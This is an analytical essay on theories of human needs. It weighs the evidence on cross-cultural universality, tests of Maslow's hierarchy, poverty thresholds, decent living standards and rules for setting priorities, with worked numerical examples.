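Psychologists have tested whether autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in Deci and Ryan's theory, have the same structure in different cultures. Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025), in *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, analyzed answers to a questionnaire on these needs from 76,597 people in 32 countries, using 22 languages. The data came from the International Sex Survey. The questionnaire has six parts because it measures the satisfaction and the frustration of each need separately.

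The researchers were checking whether the questionnaire worked the same way in different groups, a property called measurement invariance. At the lowest level, the same questions must belong together in every group. A questionnaire would fail this test if people in one country answered questions about choice and friendship as though they were about the same thing. A higher level requires each question to be equally closely related to the underlying feeling in every group. Comparing average scores between countries also requires that people with the same underlying feeling give the same answers wherever they live. Otherwise a country might score low on autonomy only because its people avoid the highest ratings on any scale.

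Grubbs and colleagues found "partial-to-strong" invariance for the six-part structure across nationalities, languages, gender identities and sexual orientations. Partial invariance means some questions worked the same way in every group and others did not. The result counts against the idea that people outside the West cannot make sense of autonomy as a distinct experience, because questions about a purely Western idea would probably not work in translation. Comparisons of average scores still need care where invariance was only partial, and people willing to answer questions about their sex lives may not be typical of their countries.

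The finding does not show that anyone needs autonomy, because invariance means only that people are reporting on the same kind of experience. Something is a need only if people also suffer without it. A questionnaire about enjoying sweets could be invariant across 32 countries, and sweets would still not be a need. To test whether people suffer without autonomy, researchers have to relate people's scores to their well-being, as a survey of 123 countries has done for a broader set of needs.

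A relativist would expect people who place little value on autonomy to do well without it, while Deci and Ryan's theory predicts that they will suffer. The most direct test of relativism would be to ask people separately how much autonomy they want and how much they have, then see whether a lack of it harms even those who do not want it. An invariance test cannot decide between the two predictions. Even a clear result in Deci and Ryan's favor would concern only the feeling of acting willingly, so it would not establish a need for political freedom.

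### What 157 South Africans valued

David Clark, whose survey Gough cites against Nussbaum's list, asked poor people what they valued. In March 1998 he and two teams of interviewers spoke to 157 randomly sampled people, about half in Wallacedene and half in Murraysburg. Wallacedene was a new township about 30 kilometers from the center of Cape Town, and most of its residents were Black African migrant workers and their families. Murraysburg was an isolated village with high unemployment, where most people were Coloured, the South African term for a group of largely mixed ancestry.

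The interviewers first asked open questions, to avoid suggesting answers, and asked people why they valued the things they named. They then read out a list of goods and capabilities for people to rate as essential, valuable, unimportant or undesirable. Clark compared the two sets of answers for inconsistencies that might indicate people had adapted to their poverty. He found little sign of such adaptation, and thought the struggle against apartheid had given most South Africans clear views about what they valued.

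In *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being*, Clark (2003) says his most significant finding was that most people seemed to share a common vision of development that did not fundamentally conflict with most of the capabilities Nussbaum and Sen propose. This is evidence against the claim that such lists merely express the tastes of Western academics. The evidence is limited because both communities he studied were in one country that had recently gone through a long public argument about rights. People in a society without that history might have answered differently.

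Clark also concluded from the interviews that most theories of development should cover more fully the practical side of survival, people's state of mind and pleasures such as recreation. Some of the people he interviewed valued status and prestige. They wanted good clothes to look presentable and avoid shame, and younger people wanted to be fashionable. Many enjoyed Coca-Cola, though others mentioned that it was clean and quenched their thirst. Coca-Cola is better described as a want, or as a local satisfier of the need for safe liquid, than as a need created by advertising, as a relativist might describe it. Nobody comes to serious harm by drinking clean water instead. Clothes are a better example for the relativist, because what counts as presentable varies from place to place, and someone who cannot meet the local standard may stay away from work or church. But Doyal and Gough recognize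 exclusion from social life as a harm everywhere.

In a review of Clark's book *Visions of Development*, Ingrid Robeyns (2003) thought the wording of his interview question prompted people to name goods such as jobs, housing and income, and to say less about what those goods were for. Interviewers had asked about "the things that make a good life," including things people already had and things they needed, wanted or desired. If she was right, the answers are better evidence of satisfiers than of needs. The second part of the interview did ask about capabilities, but people may readily agree that something is valuable when an interviewer reads it out. Robeyns suggested that focus groups or in-depth interviews might have been better.

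People who agree about what matters can still disagree about how much of it is enough. In *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, which draws on a later survey of three communities, Clark and Qizilbash found that some people set "very tough standards" for calling anyone poor. Two communities could therefore accept the same list of needs, but one could count far fewer people as in need.

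### How much of relativism survives

The claim that satisfiers vary still holds. Officials who ignore it will send people food they do not eat and build them houses they do not want to live in.

The claim that needs themselves vary is partly right. Tuberculosis and severe depression disable people whatever their culture, and the questionnaire and the South African interviews give some support to the idea that other needs are widely shared. But culture helps determine which losses would ruin a particular person's life, as with the dutiful daughter or the worshipper whose mosque has closed. A universalist can classify these losses under headings such as identity or affiliation. That is useful if it gives the person a claim to protection, but an official would still have to ask her what she stood to lose.

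Health is a counterexample to the claim that no standard can judge between cultures. Paul Wetherly, another critic of Doyal and Gough, tried to revive the claim. He argued that because they take their practical standard from the societies that currently meet needs best, it is relative to history, and so to culture. Gough replies that a standard can be relative to history without being relative to culture, because at any given time everyone can appeal to the same body of best knowledge. He calls the theory "relative in time but absolute in space." For example, a government that withholds antibiotics today fails its citizens wherever it is, though no government could have provided them in 1850.

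Gough's reply is persuasive for antibiotics because researchers can show that they work. It is much less persuasive for critical autonomy, because it is unclear what discovery would convince someone who thinks people are better off not questioning their traditions. A government could therefore defend universal standards of health and mental capacity to act mainly with evidence about harm. To defend a universal right to challenge one's culture, it would also have to argue for political freedom, and it could not present that argument as a finding of medicine or psychology.

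## Whether needs come in an order

Two people can agree on a list of needs, and agree that it holds in every culture, but still disagree about whether the needs come in an order. Part of the trouble is that "order" can mean at least four things:

- The order of emergence concerns which need motivates a person first, and which begins to motivate her only after she has largely met the earlier one. This is what Maslow's theory is about.
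- The order of felt importance is how people rank their needs when someone asks them.
- The order of contribution to well-being concerns which need makes the most difference to how satisfied or happy people are.
- The order of moral urgency concerns which need other people ought to meet first.

One person can have a different need at the top of each order. For example, a woman who has fled a war and now lives in a camp might think about food all day, but name her family when an interviewer asks what matters most to her. A job might improve her satisfaction with life more than anything else would. The camp doctor, who has seen her blood test, might think she should first get treatment for an infection she does not know she has. All four answers can be correct, so a government may learn nothing about the other orders from a study that establishes one.

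### What the early tests could show

Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell wrote the most influential review of the early evidence, *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976). They examined ten studies that used factor analysis and three that asked people to rank needs, and found only partial support for a hierarchy. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, did not support it.

Factor analysis is a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together across people. If employees who are happy with their pay also tend to be happy with their job security, the method will group those two questions. Researchers can use it to test whether Maslow was right to sort needs into five sets. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (Replication Index, 2023) that it cannot test whether the sets come in an order. Factor analysis uses correlations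 across people, whereas a hierarchy implies that some needs will have higher averages than others.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a hundred people rate the importance of food and friendship, and food averages two points higher. Subtracting three points from every food rating puts friendship one point ahead but doesn't change the correlation between the two ratings, so a factor analysis would give the same result. Ten of the thirteen studies therefore could not confirm or refute an order. The three ranking studies could at least test felt importance, but according to Schimmack none of them produced the order he expected from Maslow's theory.

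The lack of support from longitudinal studies is a more serious problem for Maslow. If meeting one need brings out the next, then studies that follow people over time should find that those who have met the first start to want the second. However, Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) note in *Winter is coming* that much of the early research came from organizational psychology and looked only at people at work. Such studies could show whether employees who feel secure in their jobs begin to care more about esteem, but they are poor evidence about hunger or physical danger, which few office workers face.

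### Which need emerges first

The best evidence about hunger comes from an experiment that the physiologist Ancel Keys ran at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945 to learn how to help people starved by the war. Thirty-six young men, all conscientious objectors, volunteered to live on roughly half their usual food for about six months. They lost around a quarter of their weight. Many became obsessed with food, reading cookbooks and collecting recipes, while their interest in sex and in other people's company faded.

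The men behaved much like the starving man Maslow had described a year earlier. Most of them kept to the diet while thinking constantly about food, which also illustrates his distinction between what people want most and what they do. But the experiment tested only the lowest step of the hierarchy. Keys kept the men safe and housed, so he could not learn whether a frightened person loses interest in love, or a lonely person in esteem. Testing that would mean terrifying or isolating people for months, so nobody is likely to do it.

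Researchers usually rely on questionnaires to study whether needs come in an order. *Maslow and the motivation hierarchy* (2013) measured how far 386 adults had satisfied each of Maslow's five needs. Greater satisfaction of each need statistically predicted greater satisfaction of the next one up. This is weak evidence that people satisfy the needs in sequence, for several reasons.

If people's sense of belonging predicts their esteem, their esteem also predicts their sense of belonging, so the correlation can't show which came first. Only measurements at different times could show that.

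Another is that some people may tend to be more satisfied with everything. All five scales in the 2013 research correlated with one another, and people who worried more scored lower on all of them. Montag, Sindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs*, found the same pattern among 850 people who answered a German questionnaire. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety, correlated negatively with satisfaction of every need, from −0.32 for belonging to −0.61 for esteem. Someone who worries a lot may rate her safety, friendships and achievements all rather low even if none of these needs comes before the others.

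The third reason is that a sequence implies more than a correlation. If people had to find belonging before they could gain esteem, hardly anyone would have esteem without belonging. Suppose that 40 people in a group of 100 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only belonging and 10 have only esteem. The correlation is 0.6, which psychologists would consider strong. But esteem without belonging is as common as belonging without esteem, so the group shows no sequence.

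Later projects share this limit. *Exploring the Progression of Maslow's Needs* (2024) compares traditional, remote and hybrid workers to see whether the predictive links between needs are stronger in some work settings than others. A difference between settings would not show which need a worker felt first.

Some researchers now look for a hierarchy of needs in what people write online. *A methodology for analyzing financial needs hierarchy from social discussions using LLM* (2026) uses large language models to extract financial needs from Reddit posts about personal finance. The hypotheses were that these needs run from short-term necessities to long-term aspirations, and that people with higher incomes are concerned with needs further up. People choose their own topics on Reddit, so the method avoids the risk of a questionnaire suggesting the answers. But income also affects what people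 can usefully discuss. Someone with no savings has little reason to ask how to invest, even if she worries about her old age. A correlation between income and the level of need would therefore fit this explanation as well as it fits Maslow's theory.

The evidence therefore supports one part of Maslow's order of emergence, that severe hunger can crowd out most other motives. No comparable evidence shows that the needs for safety, love, esteem and self-actualization then emerge one after another, so the evidence fits Max-Neef's view better, that only subsistence takes priority.

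### Which need people call more important

Montag and colleagues also asked their participants to rank the five needs by how important it was to fulfill them, giving 5 points to the most important and 1 to the least. Schimmack describes this study as having 943 people, but the researchers excluded 93 of them, mostly for not following the instructions. Belonging ranked first with an average of 3.64, followed by physiological needs (3.27), safety (2.88), esteem (2.66) and self-actualization (2.54).

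Montag and colleagues concluded that this order deviates strongly from Maslow's. Schimmack found that the same ranking places four of the five needs, all but belonging, where Maslow's theory would put them. They disagree because they interpret Maslow's prediction in opposite ways. Montag and colleagues read him as holding that self-actualization matters most, so participants who ranked it last contradicted him, whereas Schimmack reads him as holding that physiological needs matter most and self-actualization least.

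Neither prediction follows from what Maslow wrote. If a satisfied need does not motivate, adults with enough to eat might well rank their families above food. Schimmack himself suggests that people may not think of fulfilled needs as important. So the ranking is good evidence of how important needs feel, but poor evidence of the order in which they emerge. To learn about that order from rankings, researchers would have to survey people who lack both food and company.

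The wording may also have affected the result. The questionnaire described belonging as bonding "with friends/family" and gave "thirst and hunger" as examples of physiological needs. A reader may think of her daughter when she reads the first phrase, but the second is unlikely to remind her of anything in particular. The sample was also not typical of the population, since three quarters of the participants were women and people volunteered online in return for feedback on their personality and their use of digital devices.

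Schimmack got a different order when he gave a similar task to 129 of his students at the University of Toronto Mississauga in 2023. More than 40 percent ranked physiological needs first, and over 20 percent ranked them second. Safety came next, then relationships, self-esteem and self-actualization. More than 40 percent put self-actualization last. Schimmack says the results have been consistent over three years and calls the exercise the strongest evidence so far for Maslow's theory. He adds that the hierarchy is only a tendency, because some students ranked self-actualization above physiological needs.

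The exercise is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it comes from a textbook that teaches Maslow's theory and the students may already have known the pyramid. A student who has seen food at the bottom and self-actualization at the top can reproduce that order without consulting her own feelings. The German participants also read Maslow's name in their instructions, but they were more varied, aged 12 to 79, and had not enrolled in a psychology course.

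People do not rank how important their needs feel in a fixed order. They tend to put self-actualization low, and they disagree about whether food or company comes first. A government could use such rankings to learn what its citizens care about now, but should expect the rankings to change if food runs out.

### Which need adds more to well-being

Louis Tay and Ed Diener ran the most informative test of whether needs contribute to well-being in a particular order, in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011). They used Gallup World Poll answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries. For each person, they scored six needs as met or unmet: basic needs (such as food and shelter), safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. They then compared these scores with how people rated their lives, from worst to best, and with their positive and negative feelings.

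Basic needs, such as food and shelter, had a correlation of 0.31 with life evaluation, so they alone account for about 10 percent (0.31 squared) of the differences in how people evaluated their lives. The correlation for safety was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent. If needs contributed to life evaluation in Maslow's order, safety should have come just behind basic needs.

A low correlation does not prove that safety hardly matters. Scoring safety only as met or unmet can group someone whose bicycle was stolen with someone who fears for her life. Also, if most people in a country are reasonably safe, safety cannot explain much of the difference between them, even though losing it would be terrible for any of them.

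Tay and Diener also checked whether income explained their results, since rich people can buy food and shelter and might be more satisfied for other reasons. The same patterns persisted when they took household income into account.

Tay and Diener's most important finding for anyone using the hierarchy is that the benefit associated with meeting one need depended little on whether people had met the others. Hungry people with friends had greater well-being than hungry people without them, and the difference was roughly as large as it was among the well fed. If friendship mattered little to people until they had enough food, as some officials assume, the difference would be much larger among the well fed.

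Which need added most to well-being also depended on the kind of well-being measured. Basic needs were most closely linked to how people judged their lives, while social support and respect were most closely linked to positive feelings. A ministry that tracked life evaluation would see a strong case for spending on food and housing. If it tracked enjoyment in the same population instead, community centers might look like better value.

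Tay and Diener found that meeting needs was associated with greater well-being across the world's regions, which is a problem for relativists who expect such needs to matter only in the West. But they did not separate people who wanted a need met from people who did not care about it.

People tended to meet basic and safety needs before the others, much as Maslow would have expected. The order among the social and psychological needs was fairly similar from country to country, but whether people had met their basic and safety needs depended heavily on where they lived. A farmer in a poor country may have a loving family and her neighbors' respect, while whether she eats depends on the harvest and the economy. According to the University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*, Diener concluded that Maslow was "largely correct" that his needs matter everywhere,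 but that people can have good relationships and self-actualization without fully meeting lower needs.

The order in which people meet their needs is different from the order in which those needs emerge. Someone may long for company from the start but find it only after she gets a job, because she meets people at work. The order in which people meet their needs depends on what their society makes available as well as on what they want.

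Tay and Diener's data are also limited because each person answered only once. The data cannot show whether friendship causes happiness or results from it, or in what order a person's needs were met. A man who has friends but no food may have skipped a level of the hierarchy, or he may have met his needs in the usual order and then lost his job. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to interview the same people again after their circumstances had changed.

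Two studies from 2023 appear to reach opposite conclusions about Maslow's hierarchy. In *Life satisfaction and Maslow's hierarchy of needs*, Pawsey, Cramer and DeBlock (2023) used World Values Survey data from 69,000 people in 48 countries and described their results as supporting it. Financial satisfaction, health, family, friends, work and leisure predicted life satisfaction among individuals, but only financial satisfaction made a significant difference among nations.

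The results for individuals support Maslow's list of needs much better than his order. If needs contribute to satisfaction side by side, as Tay and Diener found, we would expect every level to predict it. The measures were also uneven, because the researchers hypothesized that people more satisfied with their health and money would be more satisfied with life, but for family and friends they used how important people considered them. A lonely man may think friends are extremely important because he has none.

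Rojas, Méndez and Watkins-Fassler (2023), in *The hierarchy of needs empirical examination of Maslow's theory*, tested the order more directly with a large representative sample from Mexico. They examined and rejected four assumptions that people commonly associate with Maslow: that people satisfy needs in sequence, that income is a relevant resource for satisfying them, that a need's place in the hierarchy corresponds to its contribution to well-being, and that the path from physiological needs to self-actualization is the best one to follow. They emphasize love, belonging and esteem, and recommend that development programs pursue a balance of needs instead of working up from the bottom.

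Maslow expected needs to overlap, so rejecting a strict sequence weakens his theory less than it weakens the views of his followers in development policy. The findings about well-being matter more to a government, because they are a reason not to delay every social program until incomes have risen. But reported satisfaction can adapt to deprivation, just as preferences can. Better food may add little to the satisfaction of a villager who is used to a monotonous diet, even if it would prevent her from going blind.

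Together, the surveys do not support ranking needs in a single order by how much they contribute to well-being. Basic needs matter most for how people judge their lives, but social needs matter more for how much people enjoy their lives. A person can also gain from meeting one need while others remain unmet.

### Which need is morally more urgent

Bauer and colleagues investigated what people believe about moral urgency in two online experiments in Germany in 2021. They asked people to imagine villagers who need firewood for the winter. One villager needs it to avoid a life-threatening illness, and another to avoid feeling cold. A third needs it to take part in village life, because everyone must bring wood to heat the community center, and a fourth needs it to heat a studio where he makes art in his spare time. The researchers called these needs survival, decency, belonging and autonomy.

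In the first experiment, 100 adults rated from 1 to 7 how much each villager needed the wood. The averages were 6.83 for survival, 5.99 for decency, 4.05 for belonging and 3.30 for autonomy. People agreed most about survival, which 92 of them rated 7, while their ratings of autonomy ranged over the whole scale.

In the second experiment, 200 adults divided 1,000 logs between two villagers. The supply was about enough to meet one villager's need. When one villager needed wood to survive and the other wanted it to use his studio, a need for autonomy, the first received about 465 more logs on average, a split of roughly 730 to 270. A villager who needed wood for belonging received only about 50 more logs than one who needed it for autonomy. The divisions were mostly consistent with one another. For instance, the gap between survival and belonging was about 370 logs, and adding the 50 between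 belonging and autonomy gives 420, fairly close to the 465 between survival and autonomy.

So these people recognized an order, but most did not treat it as absolute. They gave the artist over a quarter of the wood, although this made his neighbor more likely to fall dangerously ill. They also cared about who had done the work. When the needier villager had chopped 200 logs and the other had chopped 800, the needier villager's advantage shrank by about 135 logs. But when both villagers needed wood to survive, the difference in work hardly mattered.

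The results depend on the examples. A hobby studio is a weak example of autonomy, and people might have given more wood to a villager who needed it to escape forced labor. Keeping warm is likewise only a small part of living decently. Bauer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that systematically varied the kind of need and found no effect on how people divided a good. Their own participants may therefore have responded to these particular stories as much as to the kinds of need behind them.

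Even if everyone in Germany agreed on an order of urgency, they could be wrong, as majorities have been about whose needs count at all. Their agreement would give a democratic government reason to expect citizens to accept its priorities, but those priorities may still be unfair to the villager who goes without.

The other three orders cannot determine moral urgency either. Emergence concerns what a deprived person is driven to want, but people can strongly want the wrong things or not want what they need, as with a diabetic who has never heard of insulin. Felt importance concerns what people would put first in their own lives. A father may prefer going hungry to losing touch with his children, and a city helping him should take that seriously. But his preference does not settle whether the city should pay for his visits or for a stranger's dinner.

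Needs could instead be ranked by their contribution to well-being, which a government could reasonably want to increase, but surveys leave out the people whom an unmet need has harmed most. Gallup cannot survey people who have starved to death or been murdered, so its correlations for food and safety omit the worst effects of lacking them. Rare disasters also have little effect on averages. Freedom from torture would explain almost none of the variation in life satisfaction in a country where the police torture twenty people a year, but those twenty people have as urgent a claim as anyone.

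Even a complete and accurate measure of well-being would not settle whether a city should maximize total well-being or give priority to people who are very badly off. Suppose the city could raise the life satisfaction of a thousand slightly lonely people by half a point each, or that of ten hungry people by five points each. The first program would add 500 points and the second would add 50. The city should choose the first if only the total matters, but it may have to choose the second if people who are very badly off have a stronger claim.

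The evidence becomes useful, though, once a government has adopted a principle. A government that aims to prevent serious harm has reason to treat hunger as disabling long before anyone dies, because the men in the Minnesota experiment lost interest in much of what had made up their lives. Tay and Diener's results give it a reason not to postpone other needs. If having friends and family benefits people who are still short of food, a relief agency that can reunite separated families cheaply need not wait until everyone in the camp has enough to eat.

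## How much is enough, and what comes first

A relief agency that wants everyone in a camp to have enough to eat has to know how much food is enough. If it must also provide shelter, guards and medicine, it has to decide what to do when it cannot provide enough of everything. Doyal and Gough give a fuller account of how much is enough than Maslow, Max-Neef or Nussbaum, but they have less to offer on what comes first.

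### Two optimum standards and the minopt

Doyal and Gough set the threshold for health and autonomy at an optimum. They reject an absolute minimum, such as bare survival, because people can be alive and still able to do almost nothing. They also reject letting each culture set its own standard, because a society that expected little of women could then conclude that women need little. They define the optimum at two levels.

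Soper quotes both definitions. At the participation optimum, a person is healthy and autonomous enough to choose which activities to take part in within her own culture. She has the mental, emotional and social abilities this requires, and access to the means of acquiring them. At the critical optimum, she also has critical autonomy, so she can question her culture and help change it. A nurse in a dictatorship who chose her job, has a family and sings in a choir might reach the participation optimum, but she could not reach the critical optimum without the freedom to oppose the government.

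Gough distinguishes optimizing from maximizing, so a person presumably does not need an athlete's lungs to count as healthy. He acknowledges that he and Doyal use a lower standard in their statistics. The indicators in their book mostly concern avoiding serious harm and taking part in society without questioning it. Their book gives arguments for the critical optimum, but a government that adopted that standard would need other indicators to measure it.

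For each of the eleven intermediate needs, the threshold is the minopt (short for "minimum optimorum"), the smallest amount that produces the optimum level of health or autonomy. Anything more brings no further benefit. The amount depends on which optimum a ministry has chosen. For example, six years of school might prepare a girl for the work her village offers, but not for comparing its customs with those of other societies.

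### A curve that never flattens

The minopt exists only if extra amounts eventually stop helping, as they do with vitamins A and D. Gough describes the usual relationship as "asymptotic," with each extra amount adding less until, at the minopt, it adds nothing. This description is inconsistent, because an asymptotic curve approaches its maximum without reaching it, so extra amounts would never stop helping.

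A simple formula illustrates the problem. Let x be the amount a clinic spends on a patient each year, and measure her health as a share of the best that care could achieve:

health = 1 − e^(−x/k)

Here e is about 2.718, and the constant k sets how quickly the benefits tail off. Rearranging the formula shows that reaching a level of health h requires spending x = −k ln(1 − h). Spending k brings the patient to 63 percent of the maximum. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3.0k, 99 percent about 4.6k and 99.9 percent about 6.9k. Each further 2.3k closes nine tenths of the remaining gap, but no amount of spending closes it completely.

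Suppose k is $100 and the clinic has $300,000 for 1,000 patients. With a cut-off of 95 percent, it can meet everyone's need. With a cut-off of 99 percent, it can meet the needs of only about 650 patients, with nothing left for the other 350. Doctors can estimate k, but the curve gives them no reason to prefer either cut-off.

The clinic could stop when the benefit of further spending becomes too small for researchers to detect. But larger studies can detect smaller benefits, so the threshold would depend on the size of the study. It could instead stop when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. That is sensible, but it makes the minopt for health care depend on the budget and on what schools or housing could do with the money. It also requires someone to compare the value of health with that of education.

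Economists have the same difficulty with money. In *Raising the Bar*, Pritchett and Viarengo (2026) looked for the highest reasonable global poverty line. They found little evidence that more consumption stops improving households' well-being near any such line, so they looked for a level where the benefit was "near enough" to zero, and also for the level at which people achieve an adequate material standard of living. They settled on $21.50 per person per day at 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries. This is exactly ten times the World Bank's extreme poverty line at those prices, and they say they chose it partly for the convenience of a round multiple. The "near enough" test often produced much higher figures.

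The test leaves room for judgment. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends, someone living on $21.50 a day would gain a tenth as much from it as someone living on $2.15. But she would still gain about three times as much as the median Dane, who lives on about $66. People can dispute whether her gain is near enough to zero, and Pritchett and Viarengo accept that nobody can set a poverty line without making value judgments.

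The choice of poverty line greatly changes how many people count as poor. Pritchett and Viarengo's *Raising the bar* reports that 4.8 percent of Pakistanis are poor by the lower line and 99.5 percent by the higher one. In Indonesia the figures are 2.8 percent and 97.5 percent.

Any such line also excludes gains just above it. Standard poverty measures give no weight to a gain by an Indonesian household slightly above the extreme poverty line, just as they give none to a gain by a typical Danish household. Similarly, a clinic with a 95 percent cut-off would count a patient at 94 percent as in need and a patient at 96 percent as having enough, although by the formula the healthier patient would gain two thirds as much as the other from an extra dollar.

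### Sweden as the yardstick

In practice, Doyal and Gough measure the critical optimum by the most recent results of whichever group meets basic needs best overall. In the late 1980s they concluded that this group was Sweden. For poorer countries they proposed a "constrained optimum," the best result among countries at a similar level of development. They chose Costa Rica as the standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. In 2014 Gough still considered the Scandinavian countries good examples, but he also allowed for a standard higher than any country had reached, if it was materially feasible.

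The method makes it hard for a minister to dismiss the target as utopian. If Costa Rica keeps more of its children alive than another country with the same income, the other country's government has to explain the difference. Using one country as the standard also shows that a society can achieve those results together, which a target combining the best figure for each need from different countries would not show.

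The best-performing country may still not be doing well enough. If every country neglected its lonely old people, the one that neglected them least would still set the standard. Sri Lanka could be the model for poor nations in the late 1980s even though it was in the middle of a civil war and many of its people lacked physical security. Gough concedes that the benchmark "hardly constitutes the independently-derived normative threshold with which we began."

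Gough reports Soper's objection that the Swedish standard may be too high, because Sweden's extravagant use of energy and its social and economic institutions could not be extended to everyone alive or to future generations. He replies that the constrained optimum allows for this, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If environmental damage has put the optimum out of reach, people will have to accept less.

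This is a good reply about what governments owe, but it does not show that people need less. If a drought halves the harvest, an agency may be able to give each family only half the food it needs. The families are still hungry, even though the agency has not failed in its duty. Gough recognizes that the argument has moved from what people need in order to participate to what the world can provide for everyone, and says this raises more issues than he can deal with.

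Soper's objection also depends on how closely Sweden's level of health is tied to its level of consumption. Recent estimates suggest that the world could provide a more modest standard for everyone. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, calculated the resources and emissions such a standard would involve in 176 countries. They found that closing the current gap in the most efficient way would use 7 percent as much material as the world used in 2015 and emit 1 percent as much greenhouse gas. Their efficient scenario assumes renewable energy, less meat, and more walking and cycling.

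Providing the buildings and machinery is a larger task. REMASS's *New study estimates that moderate additions to societies material stocks* puts the increase in buildings, infrastructure and machinery needed to close the gap at 12 percent. Societies could achieve this by 2030 at current construction rates, but only if they put it ahead of other building.

These estimates address only part of Soper's objection, because a decent minimum is well below the best health and autonomy that any country has achieved. Other evidence supports her doubts about extending rich countries' way of life. In *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, Fanning and Raworth (2025) found that the richest fifth of nations have 15 percent of the world's population but cause more than 40 percent of annual ecological overshoot, the amount by which humanity exceeds safe environmental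 limits.

The constrained optimum also weakens Gough's answer to Wetherly, who thought that taking the standard from the best current performer brings back relativism. Gough replied that the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space." But under the constrained optimum, Swedes and Sri Lankans had different standards in the late 1980s because Sweden was richer.

Gough could defend his claim by using the Swedish standard to measure how far Sri Lankans fell short of what people need, and the constrained standard to measure how much of that shortfall their government could have prevented. The need would then be the same in both countries, and only the government's responsibility would differ. Without this distinction, a poor country that did as well as its income allowed could report that its people had everything they needed.

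### Ten standards for a decent life

A local official cannot use a benchmark country to judge whether a particular family has enough. Decent living standards are more specific. They are a set of material conditions that researchers consider essential for well-being everywhere. *Subnational survey data reveal persistent gaps in living standards* (Hoffmann, Patange and colleagues, 2025) applied ten of them to surveys of 4.7 million households in 75 low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2021.

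| Standard | What a household needs in order to meet it |
|---|---|
| Housing | A durable floor and no overcrowding, with a limit of about three people per room |
| Thermal comfort | Well-insulated walls, a durable roof and electricity |
| Nutrition | No underweight woman among those surveyed (body mass index below 18) and no wasted or stunted child under five |
| Food preparation and storage | Clean cooking fuel and a refrigerator |
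| Water | An uncontaminated, improved source close to home |
| Sanitation | An improved toilet, not shared with neighbors, and safe disposal of waste |
| Health care | No member who went without necessary treatment because of transport, access or cost |
| Education | A community where no more than 25 percent of children are out of school or lack primary education |
| Social connectedness | Devices such as a phone, radio, television or computer |
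| Physical connectedness | Transport such as a bicycle, motorcycle or car |

In the latest survey available for each country, 94.9 percent of households fell short of at least one standard, and 63.6 percent fell short of a third of the standards. The most common gap was in food preparation and storage, which affected 72.2 percent of households. Health care followed at 68.0 percent, housing at 54.8 percent and sanitation at 47.9 percent. In 21.3 percent of households, at least one person showed signs of poor nutrition.

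These figures are much higher than the usual counts of poverty. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) puts extreme poverty at 10 percent of the world's population. The Oxford Department of International Development's *Climate action must leave no one behind* (2025) reports that 1.1 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 109 countries covered live in multidimensional poverty, which combines deprivations in health, education and living standards. The counts cover different populations, but they also use different thresholds. A family with enough food, clean water and a good clinic would still be among the 94.9 percent if it had no refrigerator.

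A critic could reasonably ask whether a family that buys fresh food every day needs a refrigerator. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions depend on current technology and norms, and that governments have used formal education to suppress Indigenous cultures. They left out public safety and mental health, among other needs, because the data were inadequate. These ten standards alone would therefore give a government no reason to open a refuge for women whose partners beat them.

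Even numerical thresholds leave some cases unclear or misclassified. The article describes overcrowding as more than three people to a room, but elsewhere requires fewer than three, so its main text leaves unclear whether a room with exactly three is overcrowded. The nutrition standard would miss a starving grandfather, because it covers only women of reproductive age and young children. And because the education standard applies to whole communities, a girl whose parents keep her out of school counts as having access to education if enough other children in her community attend.

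Hoffmann and colleagues do not combine the ten standards into a weighted index, because they think that meeting one cannot make up for missing another. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index* uses fixed weights, including one sixth for nutrition. But Hoffmann and colleagues also report how many households meet at least two thirds of the standards, which gives every standard equal weight. A household with a stunted child can therefore pass by meeting seven of the ten, while a well-nourished household that meets only six fails.

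They use the same two-thirds line to study which gaps a government could usefully close first. For each standard, they calculate how many more households would cross the line if everyone met that standard. In most regions, improving food preparation or health care would have a large effect. In the Middle East and North Africa, improving transport or education would have a larger one. Focusing on selected standards would be less effective in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 12 percent of households reach the line and many lack several things at once.

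The calculation helps to identify bottlenecks, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whom to help. It would favor a household that meets six standards and can cross the line with one improvement over a household that meets only two, however badly the second household needs a clinic. It also leaves out the cost of each improvement. IIASA's *Rethinking poverty*, a summary from the institute in Austria that led the research, describes all ten needs as non-negotiable, which does not help a government that can afford only some of them.

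### Two people and three options

Suppose an agency is responsible for two people, P and Q, and scores how well each is supplied with food and safety. A score of 100 means the need is fully met. The agency can afford any one of three options:

| Option | P's food | P's safety | Q's food | Q's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

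If the agency puts food first, it will choose A, the only option that feeds both people fully. If it wants the fewest unmet needs, it will choose C, which leaves only Q's need for food unmet. Option A leaves two needs unmet and B leaves all four. If it wants the worst score to be as high as possible, it will choose B, whose lowest score is 75, compared with 40 in A and 20 in C. Option B also has the smallest total shortfall, at 70 points (10 + 25 + 20 + 15), while A has 100 and C has 80.

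None of these rules is obviously right. Putting food first leaves P well fed but in danger. Minimizing the number of unmet needs leaves Q close to starvation so that every other need can be fully met. Raising the worst score protects both people from extreme deprivation but leaves each short of both food and safety. Minimizing the total shortfall ignores how it is spread, since 70 points would count the same if they all fell on Q's food.

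The total also depends on how the agency weighs food against safety. Suppose each missing point of food counts w times as much as a missing point of safety. The totals are 100 for A, 30w + 40 for B and 80w for C. To minimize the total, the agency should choose C when w is below 0.8, B when w is between 0.8 and 2, and A when w is above 2. An official who could choose the weight could therefore use this rule to justify any of the three options.

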